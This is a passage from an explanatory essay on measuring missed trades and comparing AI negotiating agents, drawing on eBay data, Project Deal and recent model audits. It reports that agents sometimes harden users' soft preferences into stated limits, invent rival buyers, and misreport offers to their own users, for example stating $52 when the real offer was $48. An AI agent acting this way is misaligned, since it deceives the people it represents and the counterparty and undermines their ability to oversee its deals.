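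| A higher first offer means a higher buyer's value, and a higher list price means a higher seller's value | 88.9% | 69% |

The 27.0% is an estimate with some error, and it can't be exactly right because 27.6% of pairs traded. The weaker assumption about joint gains therefore adds nothing for this product. The last column is calculated from the one before it. In the third row, for example, the missed share is 1 − 0.276/0.508, or 46%. Because of sampling error in the 50.8%, the true minimum for that share could be anywhere from about 39% to 49%.

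The 46% is a share of the negotiations that could have benefited both sides, not of all the failures. Of every 100 negotiations over the phone, at least 51 could have benefited both sides and about 28 led to a sale, so at least 23 failed when they should have succeeded. Those 23 are 32% of all the failures.

Freyberger and Larsen (*Econometrica*, 2025) estimate that consumers bargaining on eBay missed at least 37% of worthwhile sales for the median product. Their July 2024 draft gave the same figure, with a range of 18% to 54% across 36 products, while their December 2023 draft gave 35%. By the same measure, the dealers in Larsen's study missed 21–26% of worthwhile sales. In the laboratory experiment by Valley and colleagues, participants missed 46% when they couldn't talk beforehand and 15% when they could. Consumers on eBay thus seem to have missed a larger share than professional dealers,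 though the goods and the procedures differed too.

Minimum estimates of missed sales are a poor basis for comparing groups of negotiators. The minimum was 30% for sellers who had given eBay secret instructions to accept or decline certain offers automatically, and 36% for other sellers. The first group may still have missed more sales, since the true figures could be, for example, 50% and 40%. Comparing two AI agents this way would raise the same problem.

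### How crossing bounds expose a false assumption

The 69% in the last row depends on the assumption that a higher list price always means a higher limit, which the data contradict. Suppose one seller lists a phone at $320 and later accepts $180, while another lists the same model at $280, refuses $200 and leaves. Under the assumption, the second seller's limit could be no higher than the first's, which is at most $180. But the second seller refused $200, so that limit must be at least $200. With enough cases like this, the estimated upper bound on the share of sellers who would take a given price falls below the estimated lower bound. No distribution can satisfy both bounds, so at least one assumption must be wrong, unless the crossing is due to chance.

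Freyberger and Larsen found that these bounds crossed for all 36 products, by 23 percentage points on average. Bounds can cross when items differ in ways that both parties could see but the researchers couldn't, such as a cracked screen in a photograph. Some bargaining models imply that sellers with higher limits ask higher prices. An evaluator who relied on that theory would have greatly overstated how many phone sales buyers and sellers missed.

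The preferred assumptions passed this test, but that doesn't prove them true, and the 46% figure is only as credible as they are. Taken literally, they imply that all buyers who make the same first offer at the same list price value the item equally. That seems unlikely when two people both offer $200 on a $300 phone because it is a round number.

Sellers' secret instructions to eBay provide a separate check on the bounds for sellers, because Freyberger and Larsen didn't use them to calculate those bounds. A seller should set the price for automatic acceptance at or above their limit, and the price for automatic refusal at or below it. If the bounds had implied that at least 60% of sellers would take $150, for example, but half of the sellers had told eBay to refuse $150, one of the assumptions would have been false.

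In 363 negotiations for the phone, the seller had set both thresholds, and these were consistent with the tightest bounds that avoided the false assumption about list prices. This is better evidence than most studies of hidden values have, because the sellers chose the thresholds privately and eBay acted on them. Still, a seller hoping for a good price may tell eBay to refuse offers they would accept. The thresholds also provide no information about the buyers.

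### What the method cannot recover

The estimates describe populations of negotiators. At least 32% of failed phone negotiations were missed sales, but the method can't show whether a particular failure was one, or whether the buyer who paid $500 for a machine got a good deal.

The records must include failed negotiations. If a dataset contains only closed deals, every seller in it accepted, so we know only that each seller's limit was at or below the price, and we can't count missed sales. Company records of signed contracts usually have this gap.

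Both studies also concern price alone. When the parties bargain over several issues, each reply reveals less. If a buyer rejects early delivery at $585 and leaves, they may place little value on early delivery or on the machine itself.

Freyberger and Larsen also assume that each party knows its own value from the start and that this value doesn't change. Suppose a buyer offers $200 for a phone, then learns that the battery is new and pays $260. Freyberger and Larsen would rank this buyer against others by the first offer, which reflects the buyer's old value, although the payment reflects the new one. They acknowledge that people can learn about their own values while bargaining, as a laboratory experiment by Preyas Desai and Pranav Jindal has shown. Negotiating with several people at once can also change someone's limit, so Freyberger and Larsen excluded overlapping negotiations, which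 made up 54% of their original data.

A party's limit also reflects its alternatives, so the party may lose little if a negotiation fails. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026) studied an online marketplace in Japan. When an item's first prospective buyer made an offer without committing to it and then didn't buy, another buyer bought the item within a day and a half in 69% of cases. The study estimates the distributions of buyers' and sellers' values, not just bounds on them, but it has to assume that people respond optimally to the prices they see.

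### Whose preferences an agent's log reveals

This method assumes that people don't accept deals they would rather refuse. AI agents can supply it with a record of every offer, refusal and failed negotiation, but when an agent accepts a price, the record shows only that the agent's policy, or way of deciding, was to accept. The principal may not have known about the offer.

The buyer in the earlier example would pay $700 for a machine but tells an agent to stop at $550. The agent refuses a final price of $560 and leaves, so the buyer misses a gain of $140. An analyst who treated this refusal as the buyer's own would conclude that the machine was worth at most $560 to the buyer, and might count it as a correct decision.

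Agents may also fail to act on what they know about their principals. In *PrefBench* (2026), language models that set prices without knowing what buyers would pay closed more than 99% of their deals, usually right away, and earned much less than a simple script that conceded gradually. If sellers' agents accepted first offers that readily, an analyst using Larsen's method would conclude that nearly every seller was happy with the first price offered.

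In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents explicit weights for the issues they were negotiating. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on the weights. An analyst who tried to infer the principals' priorities from such agreements would mostly recover the opening offers instead.

An agent's refusals can also mislead. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) uses the term "preference hardening" for presenting a user's soft preference to the other side as an absolute limit. If a buyer says they would like to stay under $550 and the agent tells the seller it can't go higher, the log shows a limit the buyer never set.

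*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI purchasing mistakes need not distort a large market if they average zero and are independent of one another. Independence is doubtful when many people use the same model. Even if both conditions held, estimates of missed trades could be badly wrong. Suppose that every buyer would pay up to $500 and every seller would accept as little as $450, so every pair should trade. Half of the buyers' agents stop at $440 and half at $560. Their limits average the correct $500, but half of the negotiations fail. In the log, the buyers in those negotiations appear to value the item at less than the sellers do, so an analyst would conclude that no gains were missed, although each failure cost the buyer and seller a combined $50.

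No published study seems to have used these bounds to recover the preferences of real principals from the logs of AI agents that bargained for them. The closest work studies the agents themselves. *PriceBench* (2026) had 28 language models make bookings to measure each model's own purchasing policy, calculating how much it was willing to pay for quality and brand. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), a study of an AI buyer in an artificial market, also does not treat the model's choices as measurements of what households want. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) considers the related problem of firms basing product decisions on agents' choices.

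An agent's words may reveal more about the principal than its acceptances do. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a language model shop for consumers described in written profiles, and found that a seller could infer willingness to pay from the conversation alone, nearly dollar for dollar. But the agent knew only what the profiles said, so the conversation could not reveal anything a real person might have left out. Inference from conversation can also find preferences that aren't there. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses a language model to extract signs of each party's preferences from a chat, and its prompt requires at least one sign for every party.

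The original logic works again when the principal makes the decision, as with the offers that need approval in *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*. Suppose the buyer lets the agent accept anything up to $480 and wants to be asked about prices from $480 to $550. If the buyer approves an offer of $500, the machine is worth at least $500 to them. If the buyer rejects $530 and ends the talks, the machine is worth at most $530 to them. If the buyer rejects $530 but tells the agent to keep bargaining, we learn nothing definite, just as with a seller who makes a counter-offer. These inferences assume that the buyer thinks about each offer rather than approving it out of habit.

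Approvals also cover only the offers that reach the principal. The buyer would have approved the $560 offer but never sees it. If an agent guesses its principal's tastes and forwards only promising offers, the offers the principal sees depend on the hidden values, which violates a requirement of Larsen's method. The agent could fix this by showing the principal a random sample of offers, including some it would normally accept or refuse on its own.

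To use such decisions, an analyst must tell them apart from the agent's. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxation when people delegate choices to AI, recommends keeping separate records of what the agent advised, any override by the person, and the final action. It also calls for data on preferences and wellbeing, since even the final action may not show what was good for the person.

A principal's choice of agent doesn't show that they would approve the agent's deals. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, 82% of participants delegated to the AI agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. Their choices showed what they believed about the two agents, not whether they would have approved the chosen agent's decisions.

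## Comparing a deal with the one another agent would have made

An evaluator can give two AI agents the same instructions, send each to the same counterparty and compare the deals. This works because AI agents can start each negotiation afresh, whereas people would remember the first attempt. Such a counterfactual audit can show which agent got its principal the better price, even if nobody knows the most the principal would have paid.

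### Why the hidden value cancels

Suppose one agent buys the machine for p₁ and another buys the same machine, on the same terms, for p₂. If the machine is worth v to the buyer, the difference between the buyer's gains is

(v − p₁) − (v − p₂) = p₂ − p₁

and the unknown v cancels. A buyer who pays $500 instead of $530 is $30 better off, whether their limit was $700 or $540. The seller's limit cancels in the same way, so the seller is $30 worse off. A price gap therefore shows who gained from the choice of agent, but not whether value went to waste. Both agents may have missed a better deal with early delivery.

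An evaluator who doesn't know a buyer's limit can still calculate how many dollars worse one deal is than another, because the limit cancels when one gain is subtracted from the other. But the evaluator can't calculate what share of the buyer's gain was lost. For a buyer with a limit of $700, paying $530 instead of $500 cuts the gain from $200 to $170, or by 15%. For a buyer with a limit of $540, it cuts the gain from $40 to $10, or by 75%.

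An evaluator can also avoid reruns by assigning agents to buyers at random. In large enough groups, buyers with one agent should value their purchases about as much as buyers with the other, so the average of v cancels out of the comparison. But this works only if every negotiation ends in a deal.

Suppose agent A always closes at $530, while agent B holds out for $500 and closes 80% of the time. If the most a buyer would pay is v, the buyer's average gain is v − 530 with A and 0.8(v − 500) with B. A is better for buyers with limits above $650, and B is better for buyers with limits below that. If the evaluator compared only the negotiations that both agents closed, B would look $30 better for every buyer, because the comparison would leave out the negotiations that B failed to close.

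The cancellation is also incomplete when the goods differ. Suppose A gets the machine late for $500 and B gets it early for $540. B's deal is better by e − 40, where e is the extra value of early delivery to the buyer, in dollars. If e is $120, B did $80 better, and if e is $30, A did $10 better. The evaluator still needs to know e, though not v.

Agents that share a market can affect each other's results. If two buyers want the only machine on sale, the one with the better agent may get it, but if both had that agent, one would still go without. The difference in results between two agents' users in the same market therefore doesn't show what would happen if everyone switched to the better agent.

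### From car dealers to names in a prompt

Long before AI agents existed, economists made this kind of comparison using people who bargained from a script. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent pairs of testers to 153 dealerships around Chicago. One tester in each pair was a white man, and the other was a white woman, a black woman or a black man. The testers were close in age and education, wore similar clothes, drove similar rented cars and asked for the same model, usually within a few days of each other. Each tester first offered an estimate of the dealer's cost, then raised the offer by a fixed rule, such as splitting the difference. They left without buying once the dealer accepted an offer or refused to bargain further.

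| Testers | Dealer's average profit at its first offer | Dealer's average profit at its final offer |
|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 |

None of the testers wanted a car, but the comparison doesn't depend on what a car was worth to them. The average final offer to black men was about $1,100 higher than the average final offer to white men, so anyone buying the same car would have gained that much less at the higher price. The gap for white women could be due to chance, but the gaps for black testers were too large for that. In 43.5% of pairs, the white man was offered a better price before any bargaining than his partner was offered at the end.

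The cause of the gaps is less clear. Ayres and Siegelman found some support for the idea that dealers used race and gender to guess how much a customer would pay, but no single theory explained the data well. Testers also can't be identical in everything except race, and *Race effects on eBay* (2015) notes that differences in demeanour are hard to rule out. Only five black men and eight black women took part. Dealers asked the black men for higher markups than the black women, but a smaller test from 1991 found the reverse. In that test, according to Ayres (1995), dealers asked black women for more than three times the markup they asked of white men, and black men for more than twice. Both tests found a disadvantage for black buyers, but its size for each group is uncertain.

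An evaluator testing a language model can change only the name in a request. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 and other models for advice in situations such as buying a bicycle from a named seller. They used 42 prompts and 40 names and repeated each combination 100 times. When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, GPT-4 suggested an average opening offer of $226 for sellers with names common among white men and $61 for sellers with names common among black women. When the prompt included the bicycle's make, model and year, the offers were $351 and $336. When it also included an estimated value of $500, they were $396 and $393.

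The name may have affected what GPT-4 assumed about the goods as well as how it treated the seller. In some answers about buying a house, it explicitly assumed that a white seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. Two prompts that differ only in a name can therefore produce advice about two different imagined houses, in which case the buyer's value doesn't cancel. Including an estimated value in the prompt leaves much less room for such assumptions. The advice was also about opening offers, and a low opening offer needn't lead to an equally low price.

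Later audits disagree about how much names matter. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) sent four models 80,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer, changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salary targets for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher priority for men. The salary gap alone therefore doesn't measure how much worse off a woman would be if she followed the advice. Some women would prefer the package with more leave, but the models recommended it without any information about the candidate's wishes.

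By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear effect of names when five models judged job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A candidate's place in the list affected the rankings at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. The models also recognised the most obvious tests as tests and gave identical candidates equal ranks.

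These results don't necessarily conflict, because Born and colleagues asked for dollar amounts, while Vohra and Ravikiran asked for ratings, decisions and rankings. Salinas and colleagues had already suggested that yes-or-no answers may be too coarse to reveal differences that show up in dollar amounts. The choice of cue also matters. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed the models' answers in different ways, sometimes in opposite directions. Names also suggest social class, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) points out, so swapping a name changes more than the group it signals.

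### Project Deal

Swapping the agent avoids this problem, because the evaluator knows which model each principal had. Anthropic did this in Project Deal, its December 2025 market for employees' belongings. Each of the 69 participants had a short interview, and then agents with $100 each to spend traded on their behalf in four parallel markets. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The same interviews guided the agents in every market, so a participant's skill at giving instructions didn't affect the comparison between models.

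Participants later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants didn't know which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had completed a survey about all four markets.

| Comparison | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person, with Opus instead of Haiku | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sold, with Opus as seller | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
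| Price of the same item, with Opus as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, with Opus as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal on a seven-point scale, with Opus | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| People who ranked their Opus results above their Haiku results | 17 of 28 | 0.345 |

The price estimates rely on 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, so each item's value to its seller cancels out when prices are compared. The buyer's value cancels out only if the same person bought the item each time. The price differences are large for this market, where the mean price was $20.05 and the median was $12. When Anthropic looked only at the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

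These comparisons leave out items that one of the models failed to sell. Anthropic also warns that the deals that took place weren't random. If Opus agents were better at finding promising trading partners, the estimates could overstate how much better they bargained. The raw averages are even more misleading because they compare different items. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. After accounting for the difference in items, the advantage of having Opus as the buyer falls to $2.45.

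The price estimates also describe an advantage over other people in the market. If a buyer and a seller both switched from Haiku to Opus, the two effects would nearly cancel, and the price would rise by about 23 cents. The extra deals might benefit everyone, since a better agent could find trades that a weaker one would miss. But Haiku users might otherwise have made some of those deals, because each item could sell only once per market and each buyer had only $100.

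### Whether people noticed

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants' rankings of their own results are weak evidence for this. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people had no preference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. But with only 28 people, the split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

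If 61% of people in general would prefer their Opus results, as in the sample, a test with 28 people would reach significance only about one time in six. The data fit anything from a slight preference for Haiku to about four in five people preferring Opus, so they can't show that people were indifferent. If anything, they point weakly towards Opus.

Participants also rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, with 4 as the balanced midpoint and each end meaning that the deal wronged a different side. The ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. These averages are hard to interpret because opposite kinds of unfairness can cancel. For example, if 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, deals that favored Opus agents would get low ratings when they sold and high ratings when they bought. The average could then stay near 4 even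 if people noticed the unfairness in both cases. Separate averages for buyers and sellers would show whether this happened.

Satisfaction ratings have their own biases, but the ranking has an advantage over the price comparison because participants compared everything their agents had bought and sold. Someone might reasonably prefer the Haiku results, despite worse prices, because the purchases included a book they wanted. The 11 people who preferred the Haiku results may have noticed the prices but cared more about the goods.

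The duplicate snowboard shows that a price comparison can miss whether the buyer had any use for the goods. In the real market, the buyer's agent, which ran on Opus, bought the snowboard, and the purchase counts as a success in a tally of deals. If another agent had bought it for $10 less, the price comparison would correctly show that the buyer would have been $10 better off with that agent. But a buyer with little use for a second snowboard would probably have been better off still with no deal. To measure that loss, the evaluator would need to know what the second snowboard was worth to him, and the price comparison was meant to make that unnecessary.

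### Swapping models on the same products

Project Deal included few identical negotiations, because agents chose what to buy and whom to approach. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in which models negotiated over real cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price. The seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets. In the main comparison, DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest negotiators, bargained first with itself and then with three weaker models.

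Weaker models paid about 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from DeepSeek-R1, and received 7–14% less when selling to it. The choice of seller seems to have mattered more than the choice of buyer, whereas in Project Deal the two effects were about equal. The averages can hide differences on less expensive items, because one house can outweigh dozens of phones, and the average payment in the baseline was $1.42 million.

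Zhu and colleagues describe the 14% as lost profit, but it is the fall in the price that the buyer paid. Since the seller's costs stayed the same, profit fell by the same dollar amount as the price, which is a larger percentage of the profit. How much larger depends on those costs. If the goods cost the seller 80% of the original price, a 14% lower price would reduce the profit by 70%.

These figures also come from only 39 negotiations, the ones that all seven pairings of models closed. This makes the prices comparable but leaves out the profit lost when agents fail to agree. Over the whole experiment, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed few deals, so its total profit was lower than that of several other models. A seller who chose an agent by its prices alone might therefore earn less overall.

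The buyer's budget also affected the price. For the same products, agents with the largest budgets got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than agents with the smallest. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent with a budget below the retail price can buy only at a discount. But some agents also stopped bargaining once the price fell within a generous budget, and some revealed the budget and then paid more than the retail price. A principal who truthfully states a high limit may therefore pay a higher price.

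### Different principals, or the same one in the room

An evaluator can also keep the model fixed and compare principals. Imas, Lee and Misra found that principals differ in how well they instruct an agent. In Project Deal, asking for aggressive bargaining made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage fell to about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less.

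Anthropic acknowledges that its result is somewhat in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra's. The two results may not conflict much, because aggression is only one feature of an instruction and participants chose whether to ask for it. A clear description of what someone wants could matter much more than aggression.

Comparing principals is harder than comparing models, because the values no longer cancel. If two principals value the machine at v₁ and v₂, the difference between their gains is

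(v₁ − p₁) − (v₂ − p₂) = (v₁ − v₂) + (p₂ − p₁)

One Project Deal participant wanted colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". If his agent paid $5 more than someone else's, he may have got what he wanted. The briefing experiment suggested earlier would remove this difference if everyone received the same value card and the same model.

Agents may also behave differently when the principal stays involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* reports 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, with and without a simulated user who could answer questions and had to approve the deal. Parties with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gains were largest in a game about the price of one item and another about dividing $100, so much of the money probably came from the other party. In two games where players could benefit by trading items they valued differently,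 the user made no significant difference.

The gain seems to come from the information that users provided. The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when the user took part only in the first consultation. It also varied by model, from 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a statistically insignificant 1.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. An evaluator may therefore rank agents differently depending on whether their principals take part.

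Misconduct towards the counterparty, such as inventing rival buyers, roughly doubled when a user was present. In 14.3% of games, agents also misled or pressured their own users, for example by reporting an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Both kinds persisted with users who sent only neutral replies. Neither was related to how much the agents earned, so comparing payouts would not reveal them. An evaluator would have to read the transcripts, as in the checks for breaches of duty described earlier.

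### Offering both parties another deal

Rerunning a negotiation can also help detect waste, because a second agent may find terms that the first one missed. The evaluator can then offer those terms to both principals. Raiffa (1985) proposed a similar procedure in *Post-settlement settlements* for people who have already reached an agreement. A neutral third party talks to each side privately and suggests a new deal, which replaces the old one only if both accept.

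Suppose the buyer and seller of the machine agree on $500 with late delivery, and the third party suggests $585 with early delivery. If both accept because they prefer the new deal, the old one was inefficient. The evaluator also learns that early delivery is worth at least $85 more to the buyer than late delivery and costs the seller at most $85 more, but not how much value the first deal wasted.

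A refusal reveals much less. With the values used earlier, the buyer would refuse early delivery at $640 and the seller would refuse it at $540, although both would accept any price between $550 and $620. A seller might also refuse $585 in the hope of getting $615. People may also refuse because they distrust the third party or want to be finished.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested the idea with people who negotiated the sale of a web domain. In one group, after each pair agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed both sides separately and suggested a new one. Both sides accepted it in 65 of 75 pairs. The suggestions kept the original price in 73 cases and added terms the parties had seldom discussed, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64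 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in a group that kept its original deals.

The procedure may work partly because revealing information is less risky once the parties have a deal to fall back on. A buyer who urgently needs the domain has good reason to hide this while the price is open, but once the price is agreed, the seller can't use it to raise the price without the buyer's consent. Still, a buyer who expects a second round might reveal less in the first, and the parties may compete over how to divide any new gains.

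Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as evidence that the new deals left at least one party better off and neither worse off. That is plausible, but some participants may have accepted terms they didn't care about because the stakes were small and the proposal sounded helpful. The group that kept its original deals also wasn't interviewed, so the attention of an interview may have raised the other group's satisfaction. Researchers could check both explanations by interviewing a third group and offering its members their original deal in new words. If those members accepted and were as satisfied as the people offered new deals, acceptance in the main experiment would be weaker evidence of waste in the original deals.

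Earlier experiments show that negotiators' failure to improve a deal is unreliable evidence that the deal is efficient. According to Yang and Nyarko, one study of a computer system for negotiators looked at 163 pairs whose deals were inefficient by their stated preferences. Only 52 of those pairs entered the second stage, and 21 improved their deal. An evaluator who treated every unchanged deal as efficient would have been wrong about the other 142.
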